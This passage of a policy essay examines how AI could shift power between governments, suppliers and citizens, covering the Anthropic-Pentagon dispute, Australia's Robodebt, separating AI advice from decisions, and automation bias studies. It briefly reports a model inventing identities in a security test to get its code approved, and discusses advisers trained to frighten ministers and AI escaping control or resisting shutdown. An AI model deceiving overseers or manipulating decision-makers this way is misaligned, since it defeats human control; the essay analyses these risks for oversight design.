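With 10,000 people the order is almost certain to fail, and with 100 it will probably succeed. Much of the protection disappears well before automation is complete. If a leader automates nine jobs in ten, the order needs only 1,000 people, and its chance of success rises from almost none to better than one in three.

The assumption of independence is the easiest to challenge. The people who carry out a government's orders share training, news and bosses, and a leader planning a coup will first promote friends and dismiss doubters. As the last column shows, even a small chance that this succeeds completely raises the risk with 10,000 people about a thousandfold, and adding more people no longer lowers it. Influence among officers can also reduce the risk, because the first to refuse may give others the courage to follow.

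One refusal may not be enough either. A leader can replace the person who refuses or deny a leak. If ten thousand people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing, ten will refuse on average. If stopping the order takes twenty refusals, the order will go through more than 99% of the time. People also have to recognise what they are taking part in before they can refuse, and a clerk who prints a list of addresses may not know who will use it.

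The table also assumes that the AI systems doing the automated jobs never refuse. They might, but 10,000 copies of one model do not provide 10,000 independent chances of refusal, because copies tend to respond to the same instruction in the same way. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing and all the copies act alike, the order goes through 99.9% of the time. A model that reliably refused such orders could protect citizens better than 10,000 obedient officials. That protection would last until someone retrained the model, so it matters a great deal who can retrain it.

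Officials who can block a coup by refusing orders can also block the lawful programme of a newly elected government. A state may not get much done if every order needs 10,000 people willing to carry it out.

### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are roughly equal in power. On one side of the corridor is the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order, provide services or protect anyone's rights. On the other is the "despotic Leviathan", a state so strong that it suppresses the society it governs. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match skilled people at a wide range of mental work.

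The corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to gain power, and each has to keep up with the other. The right balance differs from country to country, so a government cannot simply copy Denmark. New technology can shift the balance suddenly. Bullock and colleagues cite the political scientist Sam van Noort's argument that industrial employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, which gave ordinary people more power over elites. Democratic states adapted by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining. The internet later made it easier to organise against governments, and some writers credit it with the Arab Spring and the rise of populism in the West.

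AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could let the state see and record far more of people's lives, making society more "legible", as the anthropologist James C. Scott puts it. A government that can follow millions of people's movements and messages in real time needs fewer informers and can act sooner. But private groups can use AI too. Bullock and colleagues imagine organisations that coordinate hundreds or thousands of AI agents and outcompete slower, hierarchical institutions. If a benefits office still takes 100 days to decide a claim while fraudsters submit thousands of convincing ones a day, the state is becoming weaker even though nobody has taken power from it.

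In a shorter piece for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Bullock compares democracies to someone walking a highwire, with each big leap in technology as a gust of wind. The comparison slightly overstates how clearly governments can see their position. Nobody has a unit for measuring the strength of a state against the strength of its society, so a minister cannot use the theory to work out how many cameras are too many. The theory does imply that keeping AI away from the state would not automatically make citizens freer, since they may then have no protection from whoever else has it.

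### Who controls the supplier?

A state that is strong towards its citizens can also be weak towards the companies that supply its AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) quotes a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the data company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". Once a supplier is built into tax, health and defence, a government cannot easily remove it. Veitch also draws on Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who points out that governments use many of these suppliers' products to watch their own citizens and are reluctant to reveal how they work, while trade secrets law protects the companies.

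In 2026 the American government and Anthropic clashed over this kind of dependence. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

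When the talks failed, the government did much more than end the contract. President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and calls the government's written record for them "slim". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours.

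The government also made a security argument. It told a court that Hegseth did not trust Anthropic and saw a risk that the company would manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Any army that relies on software it did not write and cannot fully inspect should worry about this risk. Yet the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic called that a contradiction. The requirement also shows how much the Pentagon depended on Anthropic, since it could not immediately do without a supplier it said it distrusted.

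Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Press Rundown reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Defense Secretary's job. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

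People who dislike both mass surveillance and corporate power may find it hard to choose a side. An unelected company should not decide how a democracy defends itself, but a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks that come from outside the state. This check is fragile because a government that dislikes one company's terms can turn to another, and a harsh punishment makes other companies less likely to refuse, which lowers *p* in the calculation above.

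Buying AI from several suppliers protects a government from depending on one company, and from that company's secret loyalties, but it also lets the government look for the supplier with the loosest terms. If a limit on surveillance matters, the legislature should put it into law, so that it binds the government whichever model it buys.

### Robodebt

Automation can weaken accountability without any advanced AI, as happened with Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019, the country's welfare agency looked for benefit overpayments by comparing the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

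Suppose a student earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. The system averages her A$15,600 over the whole year, which puts her income at A$600 a fortnight, even for the thirteen fortnights when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$250 a fortnight and bills her for A$3,250, although she owes nothing.

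By law, benefits depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so average earnings could not prove a debt. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law, but the government went ahead without one. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and had collected roughly A$751 million of that amount.

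The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had expected to save almost A$5 billion. By the commission's figures, the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

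Robodebt failed every part of the accountability test for years. The letters did not properly explain how the agency had calculated the debt, and people had to disprove the debt with payslips that were sometimes years old. The government did not begin refunds until 2020, and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation that year and a further A$475 million in 2025. Sanctions were even weaker. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached its code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had already left.

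Staff did object. Early in 2017 a compliance officer wrote to the head of her department to explain why the debts were wrong, but the scheme ran for more than two years afterwards. This is the weak point in the refusal calculation, because recognising the problem and reporting it did not stop the scheme.

It would be unfair to blame AI for this. The system used a single division that was easy to check, and people chose to use it, ignored the legal advice and defended the results. But automation greatly increased the damage. Officials had previously looked into about 20,000 such cases a year, often by contacting employers, and the automated scheme at its height handled about that many a week. A modern AI system would probably detect that an annual total doesn't show the amount for a particular fortnight. But if it made a subtler mistake, fewer people would be able to find it by hand.

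### Elections, courts and citizens' own AI

Voters can remove a government that abuses its power, though elections work better against harms that most voters feel. Robodebt partly supports relying on elections, because voters replaced the government in May 2022 and the new one set up the royal commission within months. But voters had kept the old government in office in May 2019, while the scheme was still sending out debts. Fewer than one Australian in fifty received one, and an election decides hundreds of questions at once. Elections also need people to enforce the result, so they offer little protection against a coup by someone whose automated forces will obey regardless of the vote.

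Kulveit and colleagues want faster and more representative democratic processes, but they doubt that more voting is enough. If AI systems come to shape what people read and believe, giving voters more direct power also gives those systems more power.

Courts did more than voters to stop Robodebt. The agency gave up raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case. Members of a review tribunal had begun to find such debts unlawful in 2017, but the government did not appeal and kept sending letters. An appeal would have taken the question to a court whose ruling the government could not ignore. The Anthropic case shows how cautious judges can be when a government invokes security. In April 2026 the appeals court declined to suspend the designation during "an active military conflict", and described what the company stood to lose as a "relatively contained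 risk of financial harm to a single private company".

Veitch argues that the law works by sorting behaviour into legal and illegal, and that this cannot work for autonomous AI systems, which are not legal persons and do not fear punishment. This seems too pessimistic for AI that a state uses. The Australian court only had to decide whether the government could lawfully claim the money, not what a computer program intended, and it could ask the same question if the government had used even the most sophisticated AI agent. Veitch's point about secrecy is more convincing, because people cannot challenge a decision if they do not know how a system made it.

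Citizens could also use AI themselves. Some developers release open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A government can run one without fear that the supplier will change it or switch it off, and citizens can use one to check the government's work. The student with the A$3,250 debt could have shown the letter to a model, learned that the agency had averaged her income, and appealed the same evening. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also building AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep pace with opposing AI systems.

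This would help people most in disputes about facts and rules, and would hardly help them against force. The state would still have more computing power and all the records. Fraudsters could also use open models to flood the benefits office, which pushes society towards the weak side of the corridor. And if one company runs both the ministry's system and the citizen's delegate, the citizen has reason to question whether the delegate acts in their interest.

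Governments could instead limit what AI may do, by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or restricting AI's autonomy in some fields. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because the more useful the forbidden automation is, the harder people will try to get round the rules. They also admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Still, the rules are worth having even if they last only twenty years, and some of them also protect against coups and another scheme like Robodebt. The student's appeal, however well her model writes it, will get her money back only if it reaches a person with the time to read it and the authority to overrule the system.

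## How can AI advise a government without deciding for it?

The separation option tries to guarantee that such a person exists. It requires that nothing an AI system produces change anyone's legal position until a person with the authority to decide has acted. Whether this holds in practice depends on how an office sets up its computers and organizes its staff. A written rule that officials decide achieves little if the software can send a refusal letter without an official's approval.

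### One claim, from evidence to appeal

Suppose the man with the bad back applies to an office that works this way. An AI system reads his file and finds conflicting letters from two doctors. One writes that he cannot sit for more than twenty minutes, and the other that he could work at a desk. The system recommends refusing the claim and sets out the evidence on both sides. An official calls him, learns that the second letter was written before his injury, and grants the claim. If she had refused, he could have appealed to someone who had no part in her decision.

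| Stage | What the AI may do | What people do | What enforces the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Read the file, list gaps and contradictions | Decide which records the system may open | Permissions |
| Recommendation | Propose an outcome with reasons | Question it, ask for alternatives | Records |
| Choice | Answer the official's questions | Grant or refuse, and give reasons | Signature |
| Execution | Warn of errors in the payment | Release or withhold the money | Signature, power to stop |
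| Appeal | Find relevant documents for both sides | Decide the case afresh | Law, records |

Permissions are the most basic protection. The AI system's account can open claim files and write only in the recommendation field, and it has no login for the payment system. Permissions also have to cover messages, because an agent that can email staff can ask them for access. In the British security test, Mythos 5 invented several identities to get its code approved.

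A digital signature protects the official's decision from being forged or altered. The official has a card that holds a secret key. When she grants the claim, the software computes a short fingerprint of the decision, including the man's name and the amount, and the card uses the key to sign it. The payment system checks the signature before it pays. If anyone changes £400 to £4,000, the fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches. The AI system has no card, so it cannot produce a valid decision. But a signature proves only that someone used the card, not that she checked the AI system's advice, and people often miss errors in advice that is usually right.

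A named person must also be able to stop the system without its cooperation, for example by cancelling its access. The office must then be able to keep working without it, unlike the Pentagon, which still needed Claude after its dispute with Anthropic.

Records make it possible to check the other protections. They should show the system's inputs, version and recommendation, and what the official did, and the system should be unable to edit them. A judge can then see whether the official had the date of the second letter when she made her decision.

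A government can draw the line between advice and decision in other places. A strict office might show an official the evidence but hide the software's recommendation until she has written down her own view. A looser one might let software grant the clear claims and send the rest to officials. This prevents software from wrongly refusing anyone, but people whose claims it wrongly grants may have to repay the money years later. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement. Its social security code allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official. A yearly pension increase passes both tests, but deciding whether a man's back problem stops him from working requires judgement, so it fails the stricter one.

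### Answers and decisions

Runciman separates machines that give answers from machines that make decisions. AI belongs with the first kind and Hobbes's state with the second, since Runciman compares the state to a set of dice, which settles a dispute whether or not the result is right. The distinction is one of the few prescriptions in his book, according to Gideon Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker review, *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* (2023).

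One good reason to keep decisions out of AI's hands is that many public questions have no right answer that a better model could find. A model can estimate how many more people would get a disability benefit under looser rules and what that would cost, but it cannot establish that the money should go to them rather than to schools. Someone has to make that choice, and the people who lose by it need to be able to argue with that person and vote them out.

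The 2003 invasion of Iraq involved both kinds of question. Whether Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction was a matter of fact, and the sceptical British public turned out to be right about it. Runciman doubts that the wisdom of crowds could settle the wider question of whether to take part. Eagleton objects that this reasoning leaves the gravest decisions to the state and its most capable representatives. His objection also applies to the separation option, which keeps decisions with people but may leave them with very few, so whether it is democratic depends on who those people are.

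Lewis-Kraus also objects that AI systems may deceive and that the path from an answer to a decision is short. A minister who gets all her information from one system may sign whatever it recommends. He wonders whether the Cold War officers who declined to start a nuclear war would have done the same in a state run on machine advice. The best-known of them, Stanislav Petrov, did overrule a machine. He was the duty officer in September 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system indicated five incoming American missiles, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. Petrov could disagree because he had a second source of information. An official who sees only the AI's summary of a claim has no such source, so it matters that she can ring the claimant.

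### Advice that gains nothing from persuasion

The engineer Eric Drexler worked out a more detailed version at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. It could be a collection of services that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a bridge.

Advice is one such service, and Drexler explains how to train an adviser that has no reason to manipulate its client. Suppose a plan would cut the wait for benefits by *V* days if the minister adopted it, and she adopts it with probability *q*. Developers could reward the adviser for the results that follow, which on average are

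*q* × *V*.

A good plan, described honestly, might offer 40 days and be adopted by the minister half the time, which scores 20. A worse plan offers 30 days, but the adviser exaggerates the dangers of the alternatives to frighten her, so she adopts it nine times in ten. That plan scores 27, so the adviser learns to frighten ministers. Developers could instead reward the adviser for the results a plan would have if she adopted it. The plans then score 40 and 30, and frightening her doesn't raise the score because *q*, her probability of adopting the plan, no longer affects it.

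*V* is hard to measure for plans that nobody adopted, because doing so takes trials or a good simulation. Buyers may also prefer an adviser that appeals to them over one that is right, as Drexler warns. Before buying a system, a government could test for this by giving it the same facts twice, with the minister's stated preference reversed the second time. If the estimated costs change, the system is fitting its estimates to her preference.

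Drexler would also have advisers offer several options instead of one. They would drop any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, and present the rest with their costs, benefits and risks. The minister would still have to decide whether a shorter wait is worth a higher error rate.

In a later essay, Drexler extends this to whole projects and calls the result an "open agency". To clear a backlog, the minister would set a goal and a budget. Several models would draft plans, others would criticise them, and she would choose. Separate systems would then do limited jobs, such as spending three months chasing missing doctors' letters, while monitors reported problems to people who could revise the plan. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), Drexler compares this to how human institutions sent spacecraft to the Moon, although no single person understood the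 whole project. He expects the structure, in which critics compete against planners, to make the system reliable without any component having to be fully trustworthy.

This works less well if the planner and its critics are copies of one model, since they may all miss the same mistake. Drexler therefore wants them to be diverse. A harder problem is that most of the thinking happens during planning. If a plan to reorganise a health service is too complicated for the minister and her staff to check, she is relying on other machines' advice to choose among plans she does not understand. She could insist on plans with small, reversible steps, which gives up some of the benefit but lets her judge each step by its results.

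Drexler also lets AI carry out much of the work, whereas the separation option leaves that to people and their institutions. The difference matters little when software sends a reminder to a doctor, but much more when it cuts off payments or directs police, because a person doing those jobs might refuse an unlawful order.

Drexler thinks competition will lead people to hand fast, tactical decisions to machines, as in missile defence and financial trading, but won't force governments to hand over strategic ones. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, and a person can pick one quickly. A strategy that people took years to write can still provide for an immediate response. He therefore expects senior leaders to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

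This argument is persuasive for presidents and generals, who have time, advisers and a strong interest in staying in charge, but much less so for a benefits office. A single refusal there has no strategic importance, no senior official is eager to keep deciding such cases, and paying officials to read 100,000 files is expensive. If separation fails, it will probably fail first in routine decisions about people with little influence.

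### A predictor without goals

Drexler relies on how people organise AI systems, while Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to change the systems themselves. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and the pursuit of goals. They argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and could act only by answering questions. Given a question and some context, it would return a probability with an explanation.

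Its developers would first separate what people have written from what is true. The system would record that a doctor wrote that the man could work at a desk. It would treat whether he can as a separate, unknown fact and assign it a probability based on all the evidence, including the other letter. Bengio and colleagues fear that ordinary language models, which learn to imitate what people write, also acquire human drives such as self-preservation.

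Training would then reward the system only for explaining a fixed dataset, never for what happens after someone uses its answers. A forecast can still affect events. If a ministry predicts a fuel shortage, for example, drivers may rush to fill their tanks. One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody heard its prediction.

A guardrail checks answers before release. It compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the difference between their logarithms exceeds a set threshold. Suppose the chance of harm is 2% with an answer and 1% without. The difference is

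ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.70,

so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. The comparison with silence matters in government, where withholding an answer can leave someone unpaid.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that, under stated assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get serious harm past the guardrail, a predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such coordination is rare among the predictors that training could produce, and the training does not reward it. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also assumes a way to sort claims from facts, but the paper sets requirements for one without providing a finished method. For a benefits office, honest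 mistakes are the more pressing problem, since a system with no hidden goals can still rely on the wrong tax record.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and having other software do it. Bengio now wants to build a safe version himself. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the world is demanding agents, and that one can build an agent by asking an honest predictor which actions would achieve a user's goal safely. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit he co-leads, confirms that its research now includes agents. A ministry that bought a Scientist AI would therefore still need permissions and signatures to keep it an adviser.

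No ministry can buy a full version yet. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while training a model to match the leading ones would take billions. Bengio told him that people using AI to concentrate power may now be a more likely catastrophe than AI escaping control, partly because he sees a way to prevent that escape. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is why LawZero has recruited a prominent board.

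| | What AI may do | What it may not do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runciman | Answer questions | Make political decisions | Answers can steer whoever decides |
| Drexler | Draft and criticise plans, carry out limited tasks | Choose the strategy, pursue open-ended goals | People may be unable to check the plans |
| Scientist AI | Give probabilities and explanations | Pursue goals, choose answers for their effects | Users can build an agent around it |

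### Laws that reserve decisions to people

European law already contains a limited form of separation. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A parliament can therefore let a benefits office automate refusals, but must do so openly. Britain loosened its version in 2025 but kept tighter limits on decisions that use health data, such as the man's medical file.

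If an official always follows a machine's advice, the machine may in effect be making the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned a woman down after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By that reasoning, advice becomes a decision once the people who receive it stop exercising judgement. This makes the law harder to evade, but it also means an office needs evidence of how its officials use the advice.

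Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build each "high-risk" system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for benefits. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used for benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

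Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, with some exceptions. It does not otherwise require a person to make each decision, so an office could automate its refusals and still comply, provided a competent supervisor could step in. Claimants therefore also need Article 22.

American law limits which "inherently governmental functions" agencies may hand to contractors. A 1998 statute defines these as functions so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them, including those that require discretion in using the government's authority. The definition normally excludes gathering information and giving officials advice or recommendations, so it closely matches the distinction between giving an answer and making a decision. The doctrine could stop an agency from paying an AI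 company to decide claims. It may not stop an agency from deciding them with software it runs itself, because its rules are about contracting out. Congress could extend the limit to such software by requiring a federal employee to make these decisions whatever tools the agency uses.

### Weapons

States have made their strongest statements about human control on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower because it does not mention the information used to make the decision, which is what Petrov's warning system got wrong. Russia joined neither statement, and neither provides for inspections.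 But leaders have their own reason to keep this promise, because a machine that could launch without them would take away their greatest power.

For other weapons, governments have only agreed to start writing rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to this on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

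The drafters will have to settle when a human must make the decision. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgement by sending a drone to find and attack any tank in a certain valley during the next six hours, but she would be deciding before anyone knew what would be in the valley. Limits on the area, duration and types of target would make the results easier for her to foresee. Requiring her to approve each target would tie her decision more closely to each attack, though this may be unworkable against a swarm or when the enemy jams communications.

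### A company's version

Microsoft has drafted something similar for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September, that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can only complete it by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

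The code would help discourage a capable agent from looking for ways around the limits on its permissions, but it does not reserve decisions for people, since a model could follow it faithfully while deciding thousands of claims a day. A ministry would benefit from having both the code and enforced permissions, because permissions can contain a model that ignores the code, and a model that follows the code is less likely to test its permissions. The code will last only as long as Microsoft remains committed to it, so a government that wants lasting protection should write the properties it sets out into its contracts.

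### Albania's AI minister

Albania has presented itself as letting AI decide. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. Rama promised that decisions on public tenders would move step by step from the ministries to Diella and would then be free of corruption. The aim was reasonable, since Albania has a long history of procurement scandals and hopes to join the EU, and software has no family ties to bidders.

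The legal change was much smaller than the announcement suggested. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and Rama answers to parliament. Diella is not a legal person and cannot sign a contract, so an official has to sign. Formally, Albania left decisions to people. The opposition still called the appointment unconstitutional and protested loudly when the government played a video of Diella addressing parliament.

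Whether Diella advises or decides depends on what officials do with its assessments. If they sign whatever it recommends, then by the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the assessment is the decision. A company that loses a tender then needs to know how the system scored its bid, who set the criteria and who can overturn the result. Reuters (2025), in *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption*, noted that the government had given no details of any human oversight or of how it would prevent manipulation of the system. A losing bidder needs an official to examine its particular tender, and making the prime minister answerable for everything does little to provide that.

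In October 2025, Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament, but he did not make its duties any clearer. In December, anti-corruption prosecutors had the head and deputy head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Early in 2026, the actress whose face and voice the government had used for Diella went to court to stop it from using them.

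The arrests concern allegations about people, not about Diella's assessments. Still, they point to a weakness in the argument that a machine cannot take bribes, because bribes can go to the people who choose its data, write its instructions and buy its software. A firm that wanted to win tenders across the government once had to corrupt officials in many ministries, but if one system scores every bid, corrupting whoever can change the scoring may be enough.

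## Do people still decide once the AI's advice is usually right?

An official who signs whatever the software recommends has the authority to decide but isn't using it. People tend to rely too much on automated advice and to discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how people using older automation, in settings such as aviation, acted on bad advice and overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag. An official handling the case of the man with the bad back might refuse him because the software recommended it, or miss the date on the second doctor's letter because the software hadn't mentioned it.

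Governments have often responded to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to check them. Ben Green, now at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He concluded that people generally could not do the checking these policies expected, so the policies made faulty software look safe and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm it did. Green wanted agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it suited the task and that their reviewers could catch its errors. The public would then have to approve the plan.

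Green wrote before chatbots that can explain their advice in fluent prose were widely used. Such explanations might help a reviewer find errors, or might make the errors more convincing.

### What experiments have found since

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a benefits office. The researchers gave caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food stamps and other benefits difficult but realistic multiple-choice questions about the rules. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% correctly. Others saw a chatbot's suggestions, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%. When the suggestions were 96% to 100% accurate, the caseworkers' accuracy rose by 27 percentage points.

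That is a large gain, but these caseworkers still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. If they had always copied the chatbot, they would have got at most 4% wrong. On the easy questions, which caseworkers without help answered best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, for example from nine in ten right to three in ten. The caseworkers did make their own decisions, but they were not good at telling which advice to reject.

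Medical experts had similar trouble in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. The paper therefore puts the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 out of 560). That probably understates the danger of wrong advice, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Time pressure did not make experts defer to the AI more often, but it made their estimates worse when they did.

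People who supervise AI agents may notice even less. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers hid defects in an agent's work, and participants often remained confident after missing them. When a visible failure came immediately before a task with a hidden defect, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the results suggest that people stay careful only briefly after seeing an agent fail.

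Giving reviewers more to read does not seem to solve the problem. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether written analysis from a language model helped people judge a prediction, and found no significant change in their accuracy or in how often they followed wrong advice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen people use to check an agent's work so that it showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

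Other evidence suggests that the problem is smaller in real jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Where experts did work that matched their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. But expertise does not always prevent it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI advice that was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong advice cut the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

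With results this varied, a benefits office cannot look up how many errors its officials will catch. It has to measure that itself.

### What a review catches and what it costs

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 30% of the errors. She corrects 6 and lets 14 through. In general, if the system makes *N* recommendations, a share *e* of them are wrong and she catches a share *c* of the errors, the number she lets through is

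*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Both *e* and *c* can change, and they are linked. Research on older automation, summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), found that people check a system less as it becomes more reliable and get worse at spotting a signal as it becomes rarer. Workload matters too. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Hindi (2025) in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* The table shows how these effects combine, using invented catch rates and a reviewer who costs £30 an hour.

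| Wrong per 1,000 | Minutes per file | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors let through | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 50% | 100 | 100 | £50 |
| 20 | 10 | 30% | 6 | 14 | £833 |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 2 | 18 | £500 |
| 2 | 10 | 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 | £25,000 |

Claimants do best in the last row, even though the reviewer there is nearly useless. Making the software ten times more accurate helps them far more than the reviewer's inattention hurts them. A manager who looks only at the cost per error caught might also prefer the hurried reviewer in the third row, although she lets four more errors through than the careful one.

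Whether review is worth its cost depends on how much an error costs. If a wrong refusal costs the man £400 a month for a year, he loses £4,800. Paying £833 to prevent that is clearly worthwhile, but paying £25,000 is hard to justify by his financial loss alone.

The table leaves out the correct recommendations that a reviewer wrongly overturns. If she overturns 1% of the 980 correct ones, she adds about 10 errors while removing 6, so the office would make fewer mistakes without her. With these figures, review reduces errors only if she overturns fewer than about 6 of every 1,000 correct recommendations. The Los Angeles caseworkers, who often rejected a nearly perfect chatbot's advice, would probably overturn more than that.

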